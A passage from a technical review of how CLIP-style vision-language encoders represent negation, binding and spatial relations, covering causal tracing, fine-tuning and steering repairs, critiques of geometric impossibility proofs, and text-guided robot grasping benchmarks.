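Their method, causal tracing, replaces one internal state of the encoder and measures the effect on the score. CLIP's text encoder processes a sentence in 12 layers, and each layer has one state for every word position. They first recorded all the states for the negated sentence. Then they ran the plain sentence through the encoder, replaced the state at one layer and position with the recorded one, and compared the result with the image. The effect of that state is

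$$\text{effect}=\frac{S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{replaced}}}{S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{negated}}}$$

where each $S$ is a similarity with the image. If the plain sentence scores 26, the negated one 22 and the altered run 23, that single state accounts for three quarters of the difference that "no" makes. (The numbers are invented.)

In the first three layers, nearly all of the effect is at the position of "no". At layer 4 it moves towards the end of the sentence, and from layer 8 it is concentrated at the last position, which CLIP turns into the text vector. A few attention heads, which move information between positions, respond specifically to the negation, and the strongest is in layer 4. The encoder therefore carries a signal from "no" into its output.

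These traces come only from examples that CLIP clearly got right, so they cannot show directly what goes wrong in the others. However, the attention heads responded to "no" in the same way whether or not CLIP answered correctly, so CLIP probably does not fail because these heads miss the word. Accuracy also depended on the image, rising to 85% when Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only images in which the object filled at least a tenth of the picture.

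### Reading negation from the text vector

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, ran the test that best matches the colour probes from the previous section. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording, then trained a linear classifier on the state at the last position to tell the originals from the negated versions. At layer 4, the classifier was right on at least 99% of new captions for all three CLIP models tested.

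The later layers did somewhat worse, and a robot normally receives the output of the last one. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) offers evidence about the text embeddings themselves. It subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference is 31% as long as the embedding, and it points in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For two vectors of length 1, a difference of 0.31 corresponds to a cosine similarity of

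$$1-\frac{0.31^2}{2}\approx 0.95$$

So "mug" and "not mug" have nearly the same embedding by CLIP's measure, but they differ in a consistent way that a learned policy could detect. This is much like the toy encoder in the first section, where "not" had a small axis of its own.

Both results show that CLIP's text encoder registers the presence of a negation, but a robot also has to know what the negation applies to. This is easy for "not the mug", which names only one object. "The bowl, not the mug" and "the mug, not the bowl" contain the same two objects and a negation, so a policy has to recover which object to avoid. This is a binding problem, like deciding which of two colours belongs to the cube. Neither result shows whether CLIP's vector links the "not" to the right object, because the classifier only had to separate a caption from its negation and the subtraction used one concept at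 a time.

### What retrieval scores count as an error

Sammani and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure negation. A retrieval benchmark usually labels a single image as correct for each query. COCO has several photographs that match a query for a clean, empty kitchen with nobody in it, but retrieving any except the labelled one counts as wrong. They therefore had a multimodal language model check whether each retrieved image shows what the query describes and whether the excluded object is absent.

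On NegBench's COCO queries, CLIP's top result was the labelled image 24% of the time, but it passed both checks 40.3% of the time. The separate answers are more informative:

| Model | Top result shows the described scene | It also leaves out the excluded object | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
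| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's data | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

NegCLIP has the best overall score, which Sammani and colleagues attribute to its more varied training data. The last column suggests that its advantage comes almost entirely from finding the right scene. Among results with the right scene, the excluded object is absent about as often for NegCLIP as for ordinary CLIP. The column also shows that these queries are easy, since even a model that ignores negation satisfies most of them.

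Kim and colleagues tried to close this gap with COCO-Confusion, a retrieval test in which every collection includes images that contain both the wanted object and the excluded one. For the query "a car is present but no traffic light", SigLIP 2's top five results all contained a traffic light.

### Fine-tuning on negated captions

The most common repair is to continue CLIP's training with more negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* gives two figures for the resulting gain in multiple-choice accuracy, 28% in its abstract and 40% in its introduction. The results on COCO explain the first:

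| Model and fine-tuning data | Recall@5, ordinary captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| CLIP, original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| CLIP, negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| NegCLIP, none | 68.7% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| NegCLIP, negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 69.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

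The 28% is NegCLIP's gain of 27.6 percentage points. The 40% is probably CLIP's relative improvement, since no model gains 40 points. CLIP's score on COCO rises from 39.2 to 54.4, a gain of 15.2 points or 39%, and its relative gain on the video test is 40%.

The abstract also reports a 10% increase in recall on negated queries, which matches CLIP's rise from 48.0% to 57.8%. Fine-tuning on the original captions raises recall to 54.5%, so only 3.3 points of the increase depend on the negations. The multiple-choice gains are larger, but the biggest came from training on four-option questions much like those in the test. For CLIP, this left ordinary recall about four points lower than training on negated captions alone did.

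ConCLIP scores 99.7% on CC-Neg, but the test is narrow and the score is misleading. The benchmark is built from the same kind of data as ConCLIP's training set. Park and colleagues also point out that the negated caption is always the wrong one in CC-Neg, so a model can succeed by rejecting every caption that contains "no". On short queries judged using Sammani and colleagues' method, ConCLIP's top result was correct only 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original CLIP.

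To avoid this, Park and colleagues trained their model, NegationCLIP, on true captions with negations. They used a language model to propose an object likely to be in the image, a multimodal model to confirm that it was missing, and the language model again to add its absence to the caption. They made more captions from questions about images that had been answered "no", and these also cover actions and attributes. They used 229,000 image-text pairs and changed only the text encoder.

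NegRefCOCOg, a benchmark built to test NegationCLIP, has 440 descriptions such as "a man with a beard not riding an elephant". For each description, the model chooses between two parts of the same photograph that show the same kind of object. This is close to what a robot has to do when it picks one of several similar objects. The smallest NegationCLIP model chose correctly 64.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% for CLIP and 50% for guessing. Its score on VALSE rose from 71.0% to 80.2%, while its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell by about one point. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same images with their original captions raised its NegRefCOCOg score to 60.5%, so the negated captions account for somewhat more than half of the gain on that benchmark. The method also improved the smallest version of SigLIP, from 61.6% to 68.2%.

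Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, explains why ConCLIP and NegationCLIP do well on different tests. A negated caption is false if the object it mentions is in the image, and true if the object is missing. ConCLIP learned to push false captions away from the image, and NegationCLIP learned to pull true ones closer. Xu trained a model to do both, and it scored 99.6% on CC-Neg and 64.5% on NegRefCOCOg. It also improved on CLIP at ordinary retrieval. On NegRefCOCOg it beat NegationCLIP by only 3 of the 440 descriptions, so the main gain is on CC-Neg, where a model can take the shortcut of rejecting captions that contain "no".

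Xu changed only the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers, which worked slightly better than changing all of them. This agrees with the causal tracing, in which the signal from "no" left its original position at layer 4.

*HANCLIP* (2026), which presents another family of retrained models, reports modest gains on NegBench's retrieval task. With the strongest encoder, the right image ranks first for 46.3% of queries, up from 43.8%.

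### Repairs that leave CLIP's weights unchanged

If the text encoder already registers negation, it may be enough to amplify the signal. Sammani and colleagues took the direction found by their classifier, $w$, and mixed a little of it into the encoder's state $h$ at every layer:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Steering with $\alpha = 0.13$ gave a correct top result for 54.3% of 900 short queries, compared with 44.9% for unmodified CLIP and 53.1% for the version fine-tuned on NegBench's data. They conclude that steering beats every other method, but on this measure that holds for only one of the three judge models. With the other two, the fine-tuned version is ahead by one or two points. Steering still needs far less data, only 4,000 captions and no images.

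They also tested unusual requests such as "a book not made of paper". Steering put a correct image first for eight of ten queries, CLIP did so for six, and NegCLIP and the version fine-tuned on NegBench's data each did so for five. They suggest that fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to generalise, but a difference of one query in ten is very weak evidence for that.

CLIPGlasses, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, propose, adds two small networks to a frozen CLIP. One estimates the vector of the excluded object from the text encoder's states. The other chooses a weight $\lambda$, and the program subtracts the image's similarity to the excluded object:

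$$S=S_{\text{CLIP}}-\lambda\,S_{\text{excluded}}$$

A classifier switches the subtraction on only when the caption contains a negation, so ImageNet accuracy hardly changes (53.9% to 53.3%).

CLIPGlasses scores 96.6% on CC-Neg but only 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions. The second score may not be comparable with the 39% for unmodified CLIP, because Xiao and colleagues list NegCLIP at 10.2%, which matches NegBench's appendix and not the 28.6% in its main results. If they used the appendix's version of the test, the right baseline for CLIP is 16.3%, and CLIPGlasses roughly doubles it.

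The largest gains in late 2026 came from methods that pick out the excluded object in the text and score it separately. The method of Kim and colleagues, also called Know-Thy-Not, uses a grammar parser to find the excluded object. It removes that object's direction from the text vector, checks the image separately for the object and subtracts a penalty if it seems to be there. Their comparison includes an older method that only removes the direction:

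| Model | NegBench multiple choice, COCO | COCO-Confusion | Recall@5, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.4 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| NegCLIP | 28.5 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's data | 54.4 | 68.8 | 54.9 |
| NegationCLIP | 35.9 | 72.9 | 62.8 |
| Direction removed | 70.0 | 73.2 | 65.2 |
| Know-Thy-Not | 79.5 | 82.8 | 65.2 |

The COCO-Confusion score is mean average precision, which is higher when correct images rank above incorrect ones. In the last column, the apparent drop of more than ten points in recall after fine-tuning on NegBench's data is probably an artefact. The fine-tuned model started from OpenAI's CLIP, which has a recall of 54.8%, so the first row must come from a different version of CLIP. For the same reason, NegationCLIP's 35.9% in the first column is probably not an improvement on OpenAI's CLIP, which scores 39.2%.

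Pokhrel and colleagues go further and remove the negation from the sentence before CLIP encodes it. A small text model splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster", and CLIP scores the two parts separately. With a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, this raises the multiple-choice score from 24.8% to 82.4% on COCO and from 27.6% to 93.0% on VOC2007. The best results depend on comparing the objects named in all four options. A search with a single query can't do this, but retrieval still improves somewhat without it. The method also treats negation as a statement about whether an object is present, but an image can match "a fruit not in a bowl" and still contain a bowl.

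Newer encoders still need help with negation. Know-Thy-Not improved negation handling in all nine encoders that Kim and colleagues tried, including SigLIP 2. Pokhrel and colleagues also report retrieval gains with SigLIP 2.

### What these repairs would change in a robot

The experiments with these repairs used image search, caption matching, classification, image generation and segmentation. None involved a robot or a software agent, so any benefit to those systems has to be inferred from how they use the text.

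A robot that picks the object most similar to its instruction could adopt any of them. Subtracting a score for the excluded object looks most promising and resembles the negative texts Shen and colleagues used to rule out distractors. In the closest existing test, Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP's text encoder into a program that marks the part of an image matching a description. On negated descriptions, the overlap between the marked and correct regions rose only from 0.267 to 0.288.

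Correcting the similarity score has no effect on a policy that takes the text vector as input, because the policy never uses that score. Fine-tuning or steering the text encoder changes the vector, but may also give the policy inputs unlike those in its training data. Image generators are roughly comparable, since they also learn to use the output of CLIP's text encoder. When Park and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts such as "a dog not running", 29.5% of the images were correct. Replacing the text encoder with NegationCLIP's, without further training, raised this to 44.9%. In the larger SDXL, the same change raised it from 30.8% to 42.1%, but a general measure of how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.849 to 0.802.

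## Whether one shared embedding space can represent negation and relations

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that better training cannot fully repair CLIP. They try to prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent both the basic content of images and any one of attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. If they are right, a robot that picks the object most similar to its instruction needs a different way to compare them, whatever encoder it uses. But the proofs rest on strong assumptions, and small counterexamples satisfy several of the conditions the proofs are meant to rule out.

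### The four conditions

Kang and colleagues consider a simplified world with $M$ mutually exclusive kinds of object, each with one representative image and one text. An image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$ map these to vectors of length 1 in $N$ dimensions, where $N$ is at least $M$, so cosine similarity equals the dot product. The encoders may place the vectors anywhere, so the argument doesn't depend on training. If no arrangement works in this simplified world, none can work in the real one.

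Below, $x$, $y$ and $z$ are objects, $a$ and $b$ are attributes, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are spatial relations, and $x_a$ is object $x$ with attribute $a$.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Content | $I(x)\cdot T(x)>I(x)\cdot T(y)$ | A photo of a mug matches "mug" better than "bowl" |
| | $I(x,y)\cdot T(x)>I(x,y)\cdot T(z)$ | A photo of a mug and a bowl matches "mug" better than "spoon" |
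| | $I(x_a)\cdot I(x_b)>I(x_a)\cdot I(y)$ | A red mug is closer to a blue mug than to a bowl |
| 2. Binding | $I(x_a)\cdot I(x_b)<1$ | A red mug and a blue mug have different vectors |
| | $I(x_a)\cdot T(a)>I(x_b)\cdot T(a)$ | A red mug matches "red" better than a blue mug does |
| | $I(x_a,y_b)\cdot I(x_b,y_a)<1$ | Swapping the colours of a mug and a bowl changes the vector |
| 3. Space | $I(x,g_1,y)\cdot I(x,g_2,y)<1$ | A mug left of a bowl and a mug right of a bowl have different vectors |
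| | $I(x,g_1,y)\cdot I(x,g_1,z)>I(x,g_1,y)\cdot I(x,g_2,z)$ | Photos that share a relation are closer than photos that do not |
| 4. Negation | $T(x)\cdot T(\neg x)<T(y)\cdot T(\neg x)$ | "Not mug" is less similar to "mug" than to any other text |
| | $I(x)\cdot T(\neg x)<I(x)\cdot T(y)$ | A photo of a mug matches "not mug" worse than any other text |
| | $T(x)\cdot T(y)<T(\neg x)\cdot T(\neg y)$ | "Not mug" and "not bowl" are closer than "mug" and "bowl" |

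Conditions 1 and 3 also apply to the position of a single object in the frame. The last requirement reflects the fact that most things are neither mugs nor bowls, and nothing is both. The abstract states that no space can meet any two of the four conditions at once, but the proofs only show that Condition 1 is incompatible with each of the other three.

### Why a scene becomes a sum of its objects

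The first lemma concerns an image with two objects, $x^1$ and $x^2$. Condition 1 requires its vector to be closer to these two than to other objects. Kang and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. They look for the unit vector $u$ with the highest similarity to the two objects and the lowest to all the others:

$$I(x^1,x^2)=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;u\cdot\Big(I(x^1)+I(x^2)-\sum_{j=3}^{M}I(x^j)\Big)$$

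Adding and subtracting the first two objects rewrites the bracket as $2I(x^1)+2I(x^2)$ minus the sum of all $M$ object vectors. Kang and colleagues assume that vectors spread over a high-dimensional space sum to about zero. The best $u$ then points along $I(x^1)+I(x^2)$, so the scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.

For binding, they treat an attribute as a small change to an object's vector in the direction of the attribute's text:

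$$I(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,I(x)+p\,T(a)$$

Here $\delta$ is small, and $p$ keeps the vector at length 1. They choose objects with no typical colour, such as a car and a ball, so that "red" is equally close to both and $p$ is the same for both. For a second attribute $b$, the weight is $q$. By the lemma, the vector for "red car and black ball" points along

$$I(x_a)+I(y_b)=(1-\delta)\big(I(x)+I(y)\big)+p\,T(a)+q\,T(b)$$

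The vector for "black car and red ball" has the same four parts, so the two scenes get the same vector. This violates Condition 2.

### Testing the binding proof

The lemma does not follow from Condition 1, because many vectors satisfy its inequalities. The optimisation problem picks out one of them. The assumption about the sum is also doubtful. If 100 unit object vectors are at right angles to one another, their sum has length 10, far from zero, and the best $u$ has a similarity of only 0.1 with each object in the scene. The sum is zero if the vectors are evenly spaced, like those from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

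Even so, the lemma's conclusion describes CLIP fairly well. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tried to rebuild CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes by adding one vector per object. The sums explained 92% of the variance for text and 77% to 84% for images.

The weak point is the next step, where "red" adds the same vector to every object. Suppose instead that "red mug" also has a small component of its own:

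$$\text{red mug}\;\propto\;\text{mug}+0.3\,\text{red}+0.3\,\text{red-mug}$$

All the components are at right angles to each other, and the other combinations work the same way. A scene is still the sum of its objects, but "red mug and blue bowl" now has a similarity of 1.09/1.18, or 0.92, with "blue mug and red bowl". If each caption has the same vector as its image, the right caption scores 1.00 and the wrong one 0.92. This arrangement meets Conditions 1 and 2 for mugs, bowls and their colours.

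Kang and colleagues added random noise to the attribute's contribution, and the two swapped scenes kept a similarity of about 1. But Condition 2 requires only a value below 1, so 0.99 would meet it. CLIP's own vectors contain object-specific parts. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the components for separate attributes and shapes from CLIP's text vectors, a probe still identified the objects with 99% accuracy.

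Giving every combination of 100 objects and 100 colours its own axis would take 10,000 axes. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) describes a method that uses fewer axes by multiplying parts of a sentence by fixed random matrices and adding the results. If the matrix $L$ marks the object on the left and $R$ marks the object on the right, "mug left of bowl" becomes $L\,\text{mug}+R\,\text{bowl}$. Swapping the nouns gives a different vector of the same length, and dot products can still pick out the parts.

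An encoder can also learn such a scheme. Uselis and colleagues trained two transformers from scratch with a contrastive loss and cosine similarity, much like CLIP. The scenes were sequences of symbols describing up to two objects, and the training included wrong answers with swapped attributes. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, a model trained on 30% of them did worse than chance at telling which attributes belonged together in unseen objects. When training covered 40%, the model was almost always right. The models that generalised best combined attributes by something close to multiplication. These scenes are much simpler than photographs, but the experiment shows that 512-number vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent both content and binding.

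### The spatial proof

The spatial proof uses three photographs of the same two objects. The objects have the same location in the frame in the first and second photos, and the same relation, such as "left of", in the first and third. The second and third photos share neither location nor relation. Condition 3 therefore requires the part of the first photo's vector that encodes the layout to have a positive dot product with the corresponding part of each of the other two vectors.

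Kang and colleagues solve another optimisation problem over three captions. All three fit the first photo, two fit the second, and only the remaining caption fits the third. The second and third photos have exactly opposite layout vectors, so the first photo cannot have a positive dot product with both.

The opposition comes from this choice of objective. If one coordinate stands for location and another for relation, the photos can have the layout vectors (1, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), scaled to equal length. The first vector has a positive dot product with each of the others, and the location caption and the relation caption both rank the photos correctly.

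### The negation proof and a weaker demand

For negation, Kang and colleagues space the objects evenly, so that any two have a similarity of $-1/(M-1)$ and all the vectors sum to zero. They look for the vector for "not $x$" that is closest to images of everything except $x$ and furthest from $x$ itself:

$$T(\neg x)=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;u\cdot\Big(\sum_{v}I(v)-2\,I(x)\Big)=-I(x)$$

The vector for "not chair" therefore points in the opposite direction from the vector for "chair". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are only as similar as "chair" and "penguin". Condition 4 requires the negated pair to be more similar.

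The requirement that fails applies to comparisons between two texts, so the solution still works for matching an image with a text. With 11 objects, a photo of a chair has a similarity of −1 with "not chair", while a photo of any other object has a similarity of 0.1 with it.

It is also possible to satisfy the whole of Condition 4 by adding one axis that all photos and all negated texts share. Let the photo of a chair be (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the photo of a penguin (0, 0.8, 0.6):

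| Text | Vector | Similarity to the chair photo | Similarity to the penguin photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chair" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| "penguin" | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.80 |
| "not chair" | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| "not penguin" | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | −0.28 |

"Not chair" and "not penguin" have a similarity of 0.36, compared with 0 for "chair" and "penguin". "Chair" and "not chair" have a similarity of −0.8, the lowest of any pair. Adding another object requires only one more axis.

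Condition 4 is arguably too strict. "Chair" and "not chair" are both about chairs, so it is reasonable for an encoder to place them close together. We can allow for this by giving each object a "topic" axis that only text vectors use. If each text vector becomes 0.6 times its old value plus 0.8 along its topic axis, the similarity between "chair" and "not chair" rises from −0.80 to 0.35. Every similarity with a photo shrinks to 0.6 times its old value, so the rankings don't change. High similarity between "mug" and "not mug" therefore doesn't prove that an encoder cannot use the difference between them.

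A single vector cannot be close to every image that fits "not a cat", because those images are too varied, as Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) point out in *SpaceVLM*. If 100 image vectors are at right angles to each other, no vector can have a similarity above 0.1 with all of them. They conclude that no vector can separate cats from everything else with a margin, but this overlooks negative thresholds. The vector opposite to "cat" has a similarity of −1 with cats and 0 with unrelated images, so a threshold between those values separates them.

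The low scores still matter when a system compares several captions for one image. In the same arrangement, a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0 with the true caption "not a cat" and 0.71 with the false caption "a dog and a cat". This is less of a problem for a robot that compares several objects with one instruction, since only the objects' ranking by similarity matters.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues themselves use a single vector. A language model splits a caption into what it includes and what it excludes, and a formula combines the embeddings of the two parts into one direction. On NegBench's negated COCO queries, this raised CLIP's recall@5 from 47.9% to 55.1%. The gain is weak evidence that the method excludes anything, because deleting the negated part should give about the same result. CLIP already reaches 54.8% on ordinary captions.

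### An earlier proof from logic

Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, tried to show that CLIP-like models cannot be logically coherent. Brody defines a model as coherent if every true description of an image, including those built with "not", "and" and "or", has a similarity of exactly 1 with the image, and every false basic description has a similarity of exactly −1.

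Two images are enough to produce the contradiction. Suppose one shows a cat and the other shows a dog but no cat. "A cat or a dog" is true of both, so its embedding must point in exactly the same direction as the embeddings of both images. The two image embeddings therefore point the same way, and so does the embedding of "a cat", because "a cat" is true of the first image. But "a cat" is false of the second image, so its embedding must also point in the opposite direction.

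Brody leaves open what happens if true descriptions only need a similarity close to 1, but the same argument partly extends to this case. If each true description is within an angle $\theta$ of its image, "a cat" is at most $3\theta$ from the photo of the dog, yet as a false description it should be at least $180^\circ-\theta$ away. This is impossible when $\theta$ is below 45°, so no model can give all true descriptions a similarity above 0.71 and all false ones a similarity below −0.71. There is no contradiction if true descriptions only have to outrank false ones.

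### What limits a single vector

Single vectors do have limits, but they depend on how many combinations the vectors must distinguish and by how much. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search over $n$ documents in which every possible set of $k$ documents must be the top result for some query. If the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$, the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

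$$d\;\geq\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

To exclude any one image from a collection of 1,000, a system must be able to return every set of 999, and there are only 1,000 such sets. With $\gamma=0.1$, this takes at least three dimensions. Returning every possible set of 1,000 documents from a million takes at least 3,296 dimensions, more than the 512 in the smaller CLIP's vectors. These are minimums, and the true requirement can be several times higher. A vector therefore needs few dimensions to handle a simple "not the mug" but many to handle arbitrary combinations of conditions.

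A suitable arrangement of vectors may also be hard to find by training. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that search models often perform far below what the geometry of their document vectors allows, and proves that learning a good query encoder can be computationally hard. The counterexamples above show only that good vectors exist, and Uselis and colleagues needed carefully designed data to find them in their experiment.

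None of these results applies directly to a policy that takes the text vector as input and never compares it with an image vector. Kang and colleagues argue that no learned scoring method can help if two different inputs have the same vector. In the binding proof, however, two images share a vector, and their definition of a CLIP-like model requires different texts to have different vectors. The probes showed that CLIP's text vectors preserve which colour belongs to which object, and Sammani and colleagues could separate negated from plain captions inside the text encoder.

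### Comparing words with image patches

As a remedy, Kang and colleagues propose not reducing each image and each text to a single vector. Theory gives some support for this. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs search problems for which the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each one, and its text encoder computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Kang and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between every token and every patch, which produces a dense cosine similarity map with 30 rows for the text and 197 columns for the image. The map preserves word order in its rows and patch position in its columns.

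Words such as "left of" and "not" match no particular patch, so their rows contain little useful information. A program replaces each of these rows with a fixed random pattern from a lookup table, so that the scoring network can identify the word. The network has only two convolutional layers and learns from about 20,000 examples to score correct image-caption pairs highly, while CLIP stays frozen.

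The version trained on COCO photographs compares with the CLIP model it uses as follows:

| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in CLEVR scenes | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| ARO attributes | 50.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| What'sUp, spatial relations | 25.0% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| COCO, spatial relations | 50.0% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| NegBench, COCO | 25.0% | 41.5% | 48.6% |
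| NegBench, VOC2007 | 25.0% | 37.9% | 49.0% |

Spatial relations improved most. A version trained only on synthetic scenes did nearly as well on What'sUp (62.6%) but scored slightly below CLIP on both negation tests. Much of the spatial gain comes from the fixed rows, which rely on a program that recognises relational words in advance. Without these rows, the synthetic version's score on What'sUp fell to 48.6%.

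Kang and colleagues also trained a small network to score pairs from CLIP's two final vectors. It reached 25.4% on What'sUp, about the level of guessing, and they take this as support for their geometric argument. But a small transformer that they used in place of the convolutional network scored only 29.4% from the full maps, so a scorer can fail even when its input contains the information. By contrast, the single matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on part of What'sUp reached 54% from CLIP's final vectors alone.

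The maps also make object recognition less accurate. Photo classification accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.2% on Caltech101, a set of everyday categories, and from 67.7% to 43.7% on Flowers102, a set of flower species. A robot that used the maps to interpret "left of" might therefore need ordinary CLIP scores to find the objects.

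## Robot grasping by similarity to a text query

Some robots choose what to pick up by its cosine similarity to a text query. Shen and colleagues built one in 2023 and attributed 13 of its 19 failures to bag-of-words behaviour. That explanation fits some of the failures better than others. Later grasping studies suggest that cropping each object out of the scene before comparing it with the text, as many systems do, may be another cause.

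### From a query to a grasp

F3RM (Feature Fields for Robotic Manipulation), the system from the first section, stores CLIP features in a 3D model of a tabletop. A modified CLIP image encoder produces one vector for each small patch in 50 photographs, and the 3D model learns to reproduce these vectors.

The robot also has ten example grasps and placements, recorded in virtual reality, such as lifting a mug by its lip. When it receives a query, the program uses the text vector three times. It first picks the two examples whose features best match the text. For "bowl", these are the grasps of a mug's lip. It then compares the points with the query and the negative texts, which are randomly chosen object names, to remove distractors. Finally, it adjusts the gripper's pose $T$ to minimise

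$$J(T)=-\cos(q,\bar f_T)\,\cos(z_T,Z)$$

Here $q$ is the text vector, $\bar f_T$ is the average feature around the gripper, $z_T$ lists the features at 100 points around it, and $Z$ is the same list for the examples. A good grasp therefore resembles an example and takes hold of something that matches the text.

### The 19 failures

Shen and colleagues tried 50 queries in 13 tabletop scenes. An attempt succeeded if the robot grasped the right object firmly and put it in a bin.

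| Query type | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Objects from new categories | 9 |
| Colour | 7 |
| Material | 7 |
| Spatial relation | 4 |
| General, such as "mug" | 4 |

Six failures came from small errors in the gripper's position or angle, as when grasping the handle of a steel jug. Shen and colleagues attribute the other 13 to bag-of-words behaviour. Given "mug on a can of spam", CLIP responded more strongly to the can than to the mug, and given "black screwdriver", it responded more strongly to other black objects. They also show that the match for "blue screwdriver" spread to a blue bowl.

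The can of spam example fits the diagnosis well. The toy encoder from the first section gives every word its own axis, so the query is (1, 1, 1) on the axes (mug, can, spam). The mug matches one word and has a similarity of 0.58, while the can matches two and has a similarity of 0.82.

A bag of words explains the screwdriver errors less well. A black screwdriver matches both words and has a similarity of 1.00, while a black marker matches only one and has a similarity of 0.50, so a pure bag of words would send the robot to the right object. Something else must have caused the errors, perhaps the colour counting for more than the noun.

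The 3D model may also be partly responsible. CLIP divided each photograph into only 42 by 24 patches, so a thin tool shares patches with whatever lies beside it. When Shen and colleagues stored the features in a simpler network, the match for "metal mug" spread to a screwdriver and the tip of a marker. The match spread much less with the network they adopted, although the text was the same.

The breakdown by query type also casts doubt on the figure of 13. Colour, material and relational queries account for only 12 failures, so at least one of the 13 must have involved a general query or a new category. General queries did no better than relational ones, even though "mug" has no word order for the encoder to lose. With ten attempts per type and no test of the text vector itself, the figure is only a judgement about causes.

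### Finding the object before the part

*Language Embedded Radiance Fields for Zero-Shot Task-Oriented Grasping* (Rashid, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes LERF-TOGO, a system meant to let a robot hold objects by a suitable part, such as sunglasses by the frame. It also stores CLIP features in a 3D model, but takes them from image crops of several sizes. The team found that the query "mug handle" produced much the same response as "mug".

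The solution was to split the request into an object and a part, as in "mug; handle". The program finds the point that best matches "mug" and expands it to the whole object by adding neighbouring points with similar features from DINO, an image model trained without text. It then looks for the handle only inside that object. A separate grasp planner proposes grasps, and the program ranks them almost entirely by how well they match the part.

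In 49 requests covering 31 objects, the chosen grasp was on the right object 96% of the time and on the right part 82%. The robot lifted the object by that part in 69% of cases. The planner's own preferred grasp on the right object was on the right part only 18% of the time, so the part query made a large difference. ConceptFusion, an earlier 3D system that received "mug handle" as a single phrase, chose the right object 77% of the time and the right part 39%.

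Splitting the request explains only part of that gain, because ConceptFusion also stores a single vector per point and so has trouble representing small parts. In a smaller test with 20 requests, Rashid and colleagues also split the requests for the object detector OWL-ViT, which still found the right part only half the time.

The requests given to LERF-TOGO included colours when a scene held several mugs, so its high score for choosing the right object suggests that it can use a colour and a noun together. But the user has to say which word is the object and which is the part, so the system does not have to interpret grammar. Rashid and colleagues say they did not design it for requests such as "mug next to the plate".

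### Ranking cropped objects in clutter

The paper *Language-guided Robot Grasping* (2023) introduced a much larger test, OCID-VLG, with 1,763 cluttered tabletop scenes and about 90,000 generated instructions. They identify an object by:

- name, such as "chocolate corn flakes"
- attribute, such as "brown cereal box package"
- relation, such as "corn flakes behind the bowl"
- location, such as "closest cereal box"
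- a mixture of these

Several of the methods compared there find the objects in a photograph, crop each one and use CLIP to rank the crops by their similarity to the whole instruction. CROG starts from CLIP's weights and is trained end to end. It processes the whole photograph and learns to mark the target and predict a grasp.

| Method | Overlap with the target | Best grasp is correct |
|---|---|---|
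| Perfect outlines, ranked by CLIP | 35.0% | 11.9% |
| Outlines from SAM, ranked by CLIP | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Outlines and grasps from SSG, ranked by CLIP | 33.6% | 33.5% |
| CROG | 81.1% | 77.2% |

SAM is a general segmentation model, and SSG is a grasping model trained on scenes of this kind. The first row gives the clearest evidence about language because it uses perfect outlines. The overlap is then either complete or zero, so CLIP chose the right object for 35% of instructions. The low grasp scores in the first two rows also reflect a weak grasp planner, which was right only 28.7% of the time even when it was given the target.

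SSG with CLIP got fewer than 30% of grasps right on instructions about relations and locations, while CROG did well on every type of instruction. Relations and locations make up 48% of the test, so SSG with CLIP's overall score of 33.5% means that it averaged at least 37% on names, attributes and mixtures together. It may therefore have made many errors on simpler instructions too.

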